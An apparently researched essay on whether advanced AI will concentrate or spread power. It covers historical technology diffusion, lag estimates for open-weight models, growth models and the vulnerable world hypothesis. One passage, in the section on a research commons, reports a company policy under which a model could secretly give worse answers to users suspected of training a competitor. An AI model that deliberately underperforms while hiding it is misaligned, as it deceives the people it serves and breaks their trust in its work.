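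Governments have a harder time raising revenue when their countries use foreign AI. When Bastani and colleagues assumed that foreigners provided all the extra capital for automation, European deficits grew even if public services did not expand. The foreign owners spent their profits abroad, where European consumption taxes did not apply, and might pay tax on those profits only in their own countries. A country's citizens could therefore have excellent access to AI while their government lost the revenue it needed to support them.

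## Steam and electricity: how earlier technologies spread

A country that depends on foreign AI might eventually catch up by using it well or by building its own. Countries that were behind in steam power and electricity did catch up with the leaders, which is the main historical reason to expect that nobody will keep advanced AI to themselves. But catching up took decades, and the leaders made great use of their advantage in the meantime.

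### Britain's lead in steam

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769. Britain was the first country to use steam on a large scale, in mines and cotton mills and later in railways and ships. The economic historian Paul Bairoch estimated how shares of world manufacturing changed over the same period, in per cent:

| | 1750 | 1800 | 1860 | 1880 | 1900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 1.9 | 4.3 | 19.9 | 22.9 | 18.5 |
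| United States | 0.1 | 0.8 | 7.2 | 14.7 | 23.6 |
| China | 32.8 | 33.3 | 19.7 | 12.5 | 6.2 |
| India | 24.5 | 19.7 | 8.6 | 2.8 | 1.7 |

The share of the world's goods made in China and India clearly fell between 1750 and 1900, from over half to less than a tenth, though the early figures are rough. Part of the fall was relative, because factories elsewhere were making so much more, but many Indian spinners and weavers did lose their work to British machine-made cloth.

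Incomes diverged too. Angus Maddison, who compiled the best-known historical estimates, put the average British income at about three times the average Indian one in 1820 and about seven times in 1913. The UN Development Programme (UNDP) therefore probably goes too far in *The Next Great Divergence* (2026), an article about its report of the same name, when it says there was "almost no income gap" between world regions in 1800.

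Steam made it easier for Britain to extend an empire it had already begun to build. The East India Company had conquered Bengal before Watt patented his steam engine. In the First Opium War (1839–1842), British steamships could travel up Chinese rivers against the wind and current. China lost, and had to hand over Hong Kong and open five ports to British trade.

Britain tried to keep its technology at home. Until 1824 it banned skilled workers from emigrating, and until 1843 it restricted exports of machinery. The technology still spread abroad. Samuel Slater, who had trained in an English cotton mill, sailed to America in 1789 and helped to build a successful mill there from memory. A century later the United States was manufacturing more than Britain.

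Britain ruled India until 1947, about half a century after it lost its industrial lead. At its height the empire governed around a quarter of the world's people, too few to meet Stead and Hobbs's definition of extreme power concentration, and it eventually ended. But colonial rule would arguably count as a catastrophe under Grey and Segerie's definition, which requires harm to about a tenth of humanity and includes harms from which humanity can recover.

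### Why factories took forty years to use electricity well

Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882. In 1899, electric motors still provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and they did not provide half until the early 1920s. The economic historian Paul David explained the delay in a 1990 paper, "The Dynamo and the Computer".

A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which turned long overhead shafts. Belts connected each machine to a shaft, so owners built on several floors to keep the machines close to the engine. At first, many owners replaced the engine with a big electric motor and changed nothing else. This produced almost no measurable gain in productivity, according to *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats*, a summary of David's argument.

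The large gains came when each machine got its own small motor. Factories no longer needed the shafts, so they could be light, single-storey buildings with the machines arranged in the order of the work. But an owner with an old factory that still worked had little reason to knock it down, and many waited until they needed a new one.

A company that gives its staff a chatbot and changes nothing else may be making the same mistake as the factory owners who replaced their steam engines with electric motors but kept everything else the same. According to a 2025 article in the IMF's magazine, AI, like steam and electricity, will need new kinds of organisation before it reaches its potential.

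This delay gives some protection against a leader with better AI, because the leader has to reorganise too. It helps least where the leader can use AI without rebuilding anything, such as to break into a ministry's computers.

### Ding's case for adoption over invention

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that countries become powerful by using a major technology widely, more than by inventing it or dominating the industry that sells it. In the late nineteenth century Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States overtook Britain as the leading economy. Ding attributes this to the spread of machine tools and interchangeable parts through many American industries. In the 1980s Japanese companies beat American ones in memory chips and consumer electronics, and many people expected Japan's economy to overtake America's.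 It never did, Ding argues, because computers were used more widely in the United States.

Ding argues that a country's ability to adopt a general technology depends more on having many ordinary engineers who can fit it to particular jobs than on having a few brilliant laboratories. A country with the second-best AI models could therefore gain more from AI than the country that built the best ones.

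This is a good reason not to judge national power by test scores, but a weaker reason to expect power to stay spread across countries. Ding's theory is about which great power becomes the strongest, and a country that adopted AI exceptionally well could still dominate those that adopted it badly.

The theory also assumes that followers can get the technology. American engineers could hire people like Slater or take a British machine apart. They could not have done the same with a model that its developer never released. And if AI can do an ordinary engineer's work, a country with enough chips may no longer need many engineers.

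### AI as a normal technology

The best-known argument for gradual diffusion is *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), an essay by two Princeton computer scientists. They use "normal" to mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control and that it will change society over decades. They do not mean that AI is minor, since they put electricity and the internet in the same category.

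They divide the process into stages:

1. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models.
2. Innovation turns those methods into products, such as a code editor with AI built in.
3. Adoption is the decision by a person or company to use a product.
4. Adaptation is the slower change in how people and organisations work, which brings most of the benefit.

Progress at the first stage can be very fast while the last one hardly moves. For example, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that AI systems matching human diagnosticians in research settings often need three to five more years before wide use, because regulators have to approve them and hospitals have to train their doctors.

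Narayanan and Kapoor also expect such limits to give institutions time to respond to harm. They still think AI could increase inequality, as earlier technologies did in capitalist economies. They present this as their median forecast and give no probabilities.

The limits do not constrain everyone equally, though. A regulator can delay a hospital's adoption of a technology for years but has little control over a criminal gang or a secret weapons programme. Slow adaptation could even prolong inequality, because the few organisations that reorganise early would stay ahead for longer.

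Critics also doubt that earlier technologies are a good guide to AI. *AI is not normal technology* accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but argues that this would not make it continuous with earlier technologies. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) sets out the case for rapid diffusion: a sufficiently capable AI could learn on the job, adjust to each organisation and solve the problems that hold up its own deployment. Unlike an electric motor, an AI might be able to redesign the factory around it.

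### What Narayanan and Kapoor say now

Rapid progress in 2026 has not changed their main conclusion. Narayanan said in a July talk at a machine learning conference, published as *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), that the framework was correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement. He also said that no single laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work.

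On 10 November, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a new research organisation to study what slows AI's effects on society. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available, but they think people and organisations will determine the pace of change more than the models do. For instance, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials would still take years. They want researchers to ask whether trials could safely be faster.

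In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor rejected "fast takeoff" scenarios. Kapoor and colleagues now say they take recursive self-improvement seriously and plan to measure progress towards it. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers, which has improved rapidly, and its performance on open-ended tasks. When they had AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers.

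Their disagreement with people who fear a compounding research lead has therefore narrowed. Both sides expect better models soon, but they differ on whether AI will learn to do the open-ended parts of research and whether that would let it get past the slow stages of adoption.

### A billion users, but small gains so far

AI has spread much faster than electricity did. The UNDP's *The Next Great Divergence* (2025) counts 1.2 billion users within three years, nearly 70% of them in developing countries. Anyone with a phone and an internet connection can start using a chatbot immediately, whereas electricity first needed power stations and wires.

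A company can use AI without reorganising around it. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), Federal Reserve economists found that adoption was growing rapidly, but that most American companies used AI very little or not at all. They thought AI's effect on national productivity was still small, and that its recent improvement probably had causes that predated generative AI.

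In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the economist Furman (2026) separates the effect of building data centres from that of using AI by running the Federal Reserve's model of the American economy with and without the construction boom. In the model, the boom raised GDP by only about 0.3%, because most of the equipment was imported. Including the rise in share prices, the increase was about 0.6%. Neither figure includes productivity gains from AI. Furman thinks small gains are beginning to appear but calls the signs "debatable and not large".

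Some economists are more optimistic. The Fortune article *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reported the view that American productivity growth had doubled in 2025 and that the economy was entering the "harvest phase" of a J-curve. On this theory, productivity suffers while companies spend time and money reorganising, then rises once the new arrangements work.

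The headline productivity figures may be misleading, however. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* reports that output per hour grew by about 2.5% in the year to early 2026, while a measure of productivity that excludes the effect of working existing staff and equipment harder grew by just 0.07%.

The sceptics have the better evidence about AI's present effects, but small gains after a few years are weak evidence about how large the gains will eventually be. Electricity's gains also started small and grew later. An economist studying American factories in 1900 would have found little benefit from electric motors.

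### Who keeps the gains?

The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept only about 2% of the value their innovations created between 1948 and 2001. Nearly all the rest went to customers, because competitors copied the innovations and prices fell. If AI follows the same pattern, most of the value it creates will go to people other than its developers.

Even 2% of the gains from AI could put an enormous amount of money in a few hands. If AI doubled the world's output of about $100 trillion a year, developers who kept 2% of the increase would share $2 trillion a year. That is roughly twice what the United States spends on its armed forces.

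The 2% is also an average over many industries in a competitive economy. It was low because others could imitate an innovation, so a developer that kept its best model secret might capture far more of the benefit. The estimate doesn't measure control, either. A country could get nearly all the economic benefit of a foreign AI and still lose access whenever the supplier's government chose to cut it off.

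### Technology that arrives everywhere but changes some places more

Poorer countries now get new technologies much sooner than they once did. The slides for *The Next Great Divergence* (Schellekens, 2025) cite a 2018 paper by Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri on why incomes diverged anyway. They found that over two centuries, poor countries narrowed the gap with rich ones in how soon technologies arrived, but fell further behind in how intensively people used them. In their model, these two changes account for about 80% of the divergence in incomes since 1820.

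The case for diffusion needs qualifying because a shorter lag before a technology arrives does not guarantee that countries will benefit from it more equally. A country can get a few tractors or telephones soon after their invention and remain mostly unchanged.

The UNDP expects AI to follow this pattern unless governments act. In some rich countries, two in three people already use AI, compared with about 5% in many poor ones. The UNDP uses the term "capability gap" for the difference in how well countries can use AI, given their electricity, internet connections and skills. Around a quarter of people in Asia and the Pacific are offline, and fewer than one in five rural residents can do a basic calculation in a spreadsheet.

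The vulnerability gap is the difference between countries in how badly AI could hurt them. A rich country can pay to retrain workers who lose their jobs, while the Philippines may not be able to afford it. Governments with few experts may also come to rely on foreign systems they cannot inspect, which would give the suppliers influence over those governments.

The UNDP's warning matters because many poorer countries have been catching up for most of the past half-century, as *AI risks sparking a new era of divergence* (2025) points out. But the warning is a forecast based mostly on how prepared countries are, and AI has not yet measurably reversed that progress. According to the same report, AI could add about 2 percentage points to annual growth in Asia and the Pacific. The report recommends that neighbouring countries share computing power, data and models, and that they invest in teachers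 and training. The earlier One Laptop per Child project gave schools computers without enough teachers or training, and many of the machines went unused.

### Could one country outgrow the rest?

Being rich does not normally make a country grow faster. Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) that AI could change this. If AI and robots did all the work, a country could use its output to expand its workforce as fast as it could build more of them. The extra workers would produce more output and better technology, so growth would speed up. The country with the largest economy would then grow fastest.

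Davidson illustrates this with an equation in which an economy's growth rate rises in proportion to its size:

output after t years = starting output ÷ (1 − k × starting output × t)

The constant k sets how strongly size affects growth. In the invented example below, country A starts with an output of 120 and country B with 100. On the steady path, both grow by 3% a year. On the accelerating path, k is 0.0003, so growth starts at 3.6% a year for A and 3% for B.

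| Year | Steady: A | Steady: B | A's lead | Accelerating: A | Accelerating: B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | 100 | 1.2 times | 120 | 100 | 1.2 times |
| 10 | 161 | 134 | 1.2 times | 188 | 143 | 1.3 times |
| 20 | 217 | 181 | 1.2 times | 429 | 250 | 1.7 times |
| 25 | 251 | 209 | 1.2 times | 1,200 | 400 | 3 times |
| 27 | 267 | 222 | 1.2 times | 4,286 | 526 | 8.1 times |

The equation would make A's output infinite before year 28, so it can only describe a period before growth reaches physical limits. But even a brief period of such growth would make a modest lead overwhelming.

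The example leaves out trade. If all the other countries traded with one another, they would grow like a single large economy, and the leader could outgrow them only if it produced more than half the world's output. The United States produces about a quarter. Davidson notes that Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and calculates that a similar rise relative to other countries would raise the United States' share to about 70%.

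The comparison with Britain is weak. Britain started with a very small share of the world's output, and by Maddison's estimates its share was still only about 9% in 1870. Growing from 1% to 9% is much easier than growing from 25% to 70%.

Davidson is more worried about another objection, that countries behind the leader can copy it. He expects American AI companies to sell their services abroad because most of the world's factories and workers are there. An American AI might show a German factory how to build better robots, and Germany would then have the robots. For the US to outgrow the rest of the world, its government would have to block many such sales, making American companies poorer in the short run. Davidson thinks this would require an unusually united country, a group that had seized power, or an alliance determined to leave authoritarian states behind.

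Britain's failure to keep Slater at home supports the objection. But a commenter on the LessWrong version of the essay pointed out that Europeans took much of the gain from trade after 1500, even though most of the world's labour and raw materials were outside Europe and European traders competed with one another. Owning the factory may not help much if the other side has better weapons and better technology.

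Davidson also considers whether a single company could outgrow the rest of the world. It might start with $1 trillion of machinery and have nine months before rivals caught up with its AI. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion of productive capital, so to match this in time, the company would have to double its machinery every month. Davidson originally expected a doubling to take around a year once AI could do all human work. He later decided the company might have much better AI by the time it started, which made the scenario more plausible, but he would still bet against it.

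Economic size might not be enough for domination, since even a far richer country might not dare to attack one with nuclear weapons. Winter-Levy raised this objection, noting that the American economy is already about 1,000 times the size of North Korea's. Davidson replied that a country so far ahead would probably find a way to disable those weapons eventually. Most countries have no nuclear weapons, so deterrence would protect them only if a nuclear-armed ally were willing to risk war for them.

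## Open-weight models: how fast others catch up, and at what risk

AI developers have often published open-weight models that match the best closed ones within about six months, whereas Britain's rivals took decades to catch up in steam power. Many people noticed this when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 was a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI had released the first prominent model of this kind, o1-preview, four months earlier and had kept its method secret. DeepSeek published both its method and the model's weights.

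Some investors feared that cheaper training would undermine the American companies' business. Major US technology stocks temporarily lost more than $1 trillion in value, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. On Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two AI answers, R1 scored 1,400 points in February 2025, 5 fewer than the leading American model.

R1 was less useful than its scores suggested. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) even claims that nobody did economically valuable work with it. In the paper's own tests, DeepSeek didn't match o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, until the updated R1 of May 2025, 8.5 months after o1-preview came out. DeepSeek was therefore either four months or more than eight months behind, depending on the test.

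### From R1 to Kimi K3.1 Pro

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated how far major open-weight releases since 2024 lagged behind closed models. The lag is the time from the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as high to the day the open model's weights came out. The scores come from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, whose index puts models from different years on one scale.

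| Model | Developer | Weights published | Days behind at that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | July 2024 | 71 |
| R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | July 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | November 2026 | 64 |
| Ergo | Amazon | December 2026 | 175 |

Moonshot AI, a Chinese start-up, announced K3.1 Pro in October. It built the model by giving K3 much more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes, rather than by training a new model from scratch. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports a score of 65.7% on a hard test of coding agents, against 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis also ranked K3.1 Pro below Opus 5.5 and above GPT-6 Astra. In *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Willison (2026) called it the first open-weight model to score so well against frontier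 models.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 five days after Moonshot published the weights. By 3 December K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, because 29 more days had passed and no better open-weight model had come out. A lag measured this way grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open-weight model, then drops, so any estimate depends partly on its date.

### Why the estimates differ

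Epoch AI avoids this problem by averaging over many days. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The lag averaged four months, and the difference in score averaged 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (90% confidence interval 7 to 11).

These two results are not very consistent. The record on the index has been rising by about 14 points a year. At that rate, four months of progress adds less than 5 points, and an 8-point gain takes almost seven months. Epoch compares the 8-point gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

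Much of the mismatch probably comes from a lenient definition of catching up. Epoch recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the test results, and counted an open-weight model as caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. If the open-weight model must have the higher score outright, the average lag is six months, which is a better estimate of how long the public will wait for an equally good model.

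The measured lag also depends on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models* uses 17 sets of tests, nine with public questions and eight with at least partly private ones. For most of them, it counts the months between the first closed model to pass each five-point threshold and the first open-weight model to do so. The lag is 4 to 6 months on the public tests and 8 to 10 on the private ones. Developers can train their models on tasks that closely resemble public questions, which would raise their scores without making the models equally good at other tasks. Part of the difference may also arise because the private tests overstate the lag. To keep the questions secret, testers often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies, some of which may run them badly.

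The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was four months behind on short hacking tasks and seven months behind on long simulated attacks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model at hacking in October, six to seven months behind.

| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | Artificial Analysis index | 3 months |
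| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | Epoch Capabilities Index | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter test |
| *How far behind are open models* | Public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | Private tests | 8 to 10 months |
| AISI, June 2026 model | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

Researchers also disagree about whether the gap is growing. Stanford HAI found that the best closed model led the best open-weight one by 7 Arena points in August 2024 and by 49 in March 2026. If Arena points work like chess ratings, voters would have preferred the closed model in about 51% of direct comparisons in 2024 and 57% in 2026. Epoch AI estimated an average lag of three months in October 2025 and later raised its estimate to four.

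Cloutier and colleagues found the opposite trend. They divide the history of language models into three eras and measure how long open-weight models took to match the first important closed model of each. The lag was 8.5 months for reasoning models and 4.8 months for the agents that followed, and they say the lag has roughly halved with each era.

Open-weight models may be reaching each level of ability sooner after closed models do, even as the leading closed models move further ahead, because everyone is moving faster. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) points out that in June 2026, GLM-5.2 matched a closed model that was only 3.4 months old. But GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index when Claude Fable 5 already had 60.

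Lambert warns in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* (2026) that a single number for the gap also doesn't show which abilities open-weight models have matched. The lag seems to be about three or four months on popular tests and six to ten months on unfamiliar or difficult work.

### How followers catch up

The simplest way to catch up is to read what other developers publish. DeepSeek trained R1 with a method called GRPO, in which the model writes several answers to the same question and a fixed rule scores them, for instance by checking whether the final number is correct. Training then makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. The method doesn't need a second model to judge the answers. Once DeepSeek had described it, any developer could use it.

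Rivals can learn from a leader's product even when the leader publishes nothing. OpenAI did not explain how o1 worked, but anyone could see that a model did better when it reasoned for longer. A follower that knows an idea works can avoid spending money on failed alternatives.

Distillation lets a developer train a model on a stronger model's answers to many questions, even without the stronger model's weights. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that testers at Graphistry suggested Z.ai had made GLM-5.2 this way from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond to the accusation.

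Training a model to a given level of capability also takes less compute over time. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came within 2 points of GPT-5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index less than six months after GPT-5's release. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took about one-eleventh as much compute to train as GPT-5, though the figure for GPT-5 is speculative.

### What could stop them

Closed developers could make distillation harder. In the autumn of 2026, three US security agencies took action against it, and OpenAI published its first report on its own countermeasures. In *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, the Chinese commentator 佘 (2026) argues that K3.1 Pro improved despite these defences, so Chinese developers cannot be relying on distillation alone. That is plausible, but K3.1 Pro is weak evidence for it because Moonshot built the model on K3, which came out before the new measures, and could have collected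 answers from American models before then.

Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers could also pull ahead by training their models directly on user feedback, which followers may be unable to copy. A company that publishes its weights gets little such feedback from people who run the model on their own machines.

A shortage of chips would slow followers even if they knew exactly what to do. Chinese developers released smaller, faster models between late July and October, but no new flagship. 佘 notes that they have less money and computing power than their American rivals. If each generation needs far more compute than the last, more efficient training may not be enough for them to keep up.

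Finally, developers could stop publishing weights. Meta published Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, but in April 2026 it released Muse Spark only as a closed model. Alibaba publishes many of its Qwen models but only sells access to others, such as Qwen3-Max. A company that gives away its best model has to earn money some other way, and a government might decide the model is too useful to share with its enemies.

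Without the Chinese companies, open-weight models would be much further behind. On 3 December the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, almost twice as far as K3.1 Pro. If the Chinese companies stopped releasing models, people could keep the ones they had already downloaded, but those would fall further behind every month.

### Why a short lag might prevent domination

People who expect AI to spread widely can make a strong case from this record. Under Stead and Hobbs's definition, extreme power concentration has to become entrenched, which takes time. The United States was the only country with the atomic bomb for four years and did not come close to entrenching that kind of power. If anyone with enough chips can run an equally good model within six months, the leader's opponents will have similar hacking tools and strategic advice before the leader can entrench its power.

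Any capable developer in any country can also end a lead by publishing its model's weights. Nobody can recall the copies afterwards, and a letter like the one that stopped Fable 5 in June could not shut them down.

The lag has stayed short despite serious efforts to lengthen it. Since R1, American developers have spent heavily, the US government has restricted exports of advanced chips to China, and closed developers have tried to block distillation. Yet by Raschka's measure, K3.1 Pro was closer to the frontier at release than R1 was.

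### Why months might still be enough

A fixed lag in time becomes a larger gap in capability when progress speeds up. If progress became ten times as fast and the lag stayed at four months, the gap would grow from about 5 points on Epoch's index to 47. That is more than the 32-point improvement from the original GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-5.5 in April 2026.

So far, followers have sped up along with the leaders. The average time between major releases fell from 213 days in Cloutier and colleagues' first era to 51 days in their third, and catch-up times also fell. This is good evidence against a fixed lag, but only while followers can buy most of the AI tools that leading developers use.

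Estimates of the lag also usually start from the day a closed model goes on sale. If Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February, as Cloutier and colleagues assume for the sake of argument, 114 days passed before the public got Fable 5. With a further three-month lag, people who rely on open-weight models would be about seven months behind Anthropic's own staff.

Popular tests can miss large differences in the abilities that matter most in a conflict. Kimi K3 scored higher than Fable 5 in Cloutier and colleagues' combined tests, although Cloutier and colleagues still preferred Fable for their own work. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that American and British government testers set 41 hacking tasks for K3 in July. K3 never achieved the most severe outcome, which was running code of its own choosing on the target. The best closed models, without their safeguards, did so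 20 times on average. An army or a ministry that relied on K3 because the model was "three months behind" could have badly misjudged its own position.

Weights are also of little use without compute. K3.1 Pro has about 3 trillion parameters (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). Even if each parameter takes only half a byte, holding one copy of the model requires 1.5 terabytes of memory, or about 19 Nvidia H100 chips. Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026) points out that AI is moving into ever larger data centres, whereas computers in the 1970s became smaller and more widely distributed. The few owners who can afford such systems might capture all the economic value the systems create.

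Most users can avoid buying chips by renting a hosted model. One hosting company, Fireworks, processes over 40 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day. These customers again depend on a supplier, but they can switch to another that offers the same model. People who want to run a model on a single consumer graphics card have to wait longer. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for such a card trailed the best models by up to a year.

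Being able to rent chips protects an ordinary business from a monopoly, but it does much less to protect a country in a contest with a superpower that has far more chips. A short lag between the best closed models and open-weight ones therefore makes it hard for a company to dominate by slowly exploiting a better product, but gives much weaker protection against a sudden attack by someone with both a secret model and most of the chips.

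### What diffusion looks like in Africa

Many African developers already build on Chinese open-weight models. In *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa*, Munga (2026) argues that these developers choose models for practical reasons such as cost and control, and that using a Chinese model does not mean siding with China.

In Uganda, for example, developers built Sunflower, a multilingual language model, on Alibaba's Qwen 3. For newer work they switched to Gemma, an open-weight model from Google. Gemma cost about as much to train but needed less compute to run. It could also fit on a phone and handle speech, which is useful where many people cannot read well. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, hosts more than 150,000 models derived from Qwen and 83,000 from Google's models.

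Sunflower's developers needed a model they could adapt to languages that large companies had neglected, even if it was not the best in the world. They could change suppliers when a better option appeared. A foreign government cannot take away the copy they have, but they still depend on Alibaba or Google for the next version.

Access to open-weight models is valuable, but it does not create a balance of power. A model on a phone in Uganda can help a farmer or a patient without making it any harder for a company with a huge data centre to influence Uganda's government. The number of derived models also does not measure how many people use them or how much those people benefit.

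### The danger of giving everyone access

Nick Bostrom, who warned in *Superintelligence* about a single project getting too far ahead, describes an opposite danger in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been beneficial or mixed, but a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons require rare materials and large factories, but Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made one with a piece of metal, two sheets of glass and an electric current. Some people would have used it, and cities might not have survived.

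Nick Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" proposes that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes in basic ways. At present, governments cannot reliably stop individuals from secretly preparing an attack, countries cannot reliably solve global problems together, and a few people would cause mass destruction if they could.

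Simple arithmetic explains why the number of people with access matters. If each of n people independently has a probability p of causing a catastrophe in a given year, then:

chance of at least one catastrophe = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose, for illustration, that p is one in 10 million. The chance is then about 2% a year if 200 organisations each give 1,000 staff access to a dangerous model, and 63% if 10 million people have access. Vetting users reduces both n and p, while better defences reduce p for everyone.

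Users can strip the safety controls out of a downloaded model. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's warning that the shrinking lag between frontier and open-weight models leaves defenders less time to prepare. These risks are the basic case for keeping a few dangerous capabilities from spreading, even if most AI is open.

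There is already evidence that open-weight models pose a real but limited danger. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. Firefox's developer, Mozilla, had published the fixes but not yet delivered them to users. Such attacks could do serious harm, but far less than Bostrom's black ball would. K3 failed on the most severe hacking tasks, which also suggests that not every strong open-weight model is a capable weapon.

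Chinese developers have begun to take precautions. Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026), but that is very little time for organisations that need months to repair their systems. Moonshot went further and deliberately reduced K3.1 Pro's ability to write working attacks (Maier, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). This is better because it does not depend on refusals, which a user can remove, but a skilled group could try to train the ability back in.

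Bostrom thinks that stabilising a vulnerable world might require extremely effective surveillance and much stronger global government, and he acknowledges that these could help a tyrant. Whoever enforced a ban on a dangerous technology would also need access to it, or at least to AI good enough to detect it, and someone planning a coup would want the same privileged access.

### Defence and a research commons

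In "My techno-optimism" (2023), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed avoiding both dangers by favouring technologies that help people defend themselves over those that help them attack. Defensive technologies include air filters and faster vaccines against engineered diseases, and software mathematically proved to be secure. If defence is easy, people can have powerful tools without needing an equally powerful ruler to protect them from one another.

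The proposal is attractive because good defences reduce the harm from a monopoly as well as from wide access. Secure software would protect a parliament from criminals and from a president with a secret model. But putting air filters in the world's buildings would take years, while open-weight models catch up with closed ones in months. Some attacks may also have no affordable defence. In a 2025 follow-up, Buterin himself suggested that the world might need the ability to cut available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two in an emergency, a power that some person or institution would have to hold.

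In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski (2026) proposes a shared research organisation. Konwinski, who co-founded the software company Databricks, accepts that advanced AI could help people make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and does not call for openness regardless of the risk. Konwinski's main complaint is that a few companies now decide who may work at the frontier. Anthropic, for instance, adopted a policy under which its model could secretly give worse answers to users who seemed to be training a competitor, but reversed it after researchers objected.

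Konwinski wants universities, companies, governments and philanthropists to fund a research commons where leading scientists could use the best models and enough compute to study them. They could look for dangers that a company had missed or preferred not to publicise. Konwinski compares this to the open standards behind the internet, which let anyone build a website without asking a telephone company for permission. The comparison fails for the most dangerous AI, which, unlike a web standard, could help someone make a weapon.

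Money is another problem. According to *The fight to keep AI research in the open* (Heath, 2026), Konwinski, who co-founded the non-profit Laude Institute, is spending $100 million through it, while training a new frontier model costs billions. Konwinski concedes that the commons would not match the largest companies' budgets, but hopes that having less money would push its researchers towards ideas the companies had overlooked.

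The commons would be most useful for checking companies' claims, which depends more on having access to their models than on being able to build a rival. Konwinski does not explain who would choose the researchers or decide whether to publish the weights of a dangerous model they built. If the commons kept such a model private, its members would become another small group with privileged access. They would probably be a safer group than a single company's executives, because scientists from many institutions would know what the model could do.

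## Falling prices and unequal budgets

A small organisation with an excellent open-weight model still has to pay for chips to run it, and a large company can afford far more of them. The cost of any given AI task is falling extremely fast, which is the main economic reason to expect AI to reach everyone. But the heaviest users are spending more on AI every month.

### How fast prices fall

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost at which any AI can reach a given score on a test, which they call the price of thought. Over three years, on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill, this price fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year.

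One of the tests is a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level physics, chemistry and biology. In January 2025, an OpenAI reasoning model could answer 75% of the questions correctly at an average cost of about $300 per thousand questions. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 40 cents per thousand.

Prices fall fastest when a capability is new, by 66% in a quarter at first and at about half that rate two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that a developer can briefly charge extra for something only its model can do, until competitors catch up. Competition is strong. Fortune (2026) reported in September that the effective price businesses paid OpenAI had fallen 38% since the start of August, while Anthropic's had fallen 22%. Only 3.6% of businesses on Ramp, a platform for managing company spending, used open-source or Chinese models, so few of these customers had switched to the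 cheap alternatives.

The 13-fold figure is uncertain. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of a fixed level of performance falls 5-fold to 10-fold a year, and cites earlier estimates from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold, depending on the test and the level. The price of finished work may also fall more slowly than the price of a given test score. A commenter on Roodman and Bye's article pointed out that open-ended work needs retries, checks and often a person to approve the result, and expected the full cost to fall much more slowly. Another noted that investors let AI companies sell at a loss, so part of the fall in price may come from this subsidy.

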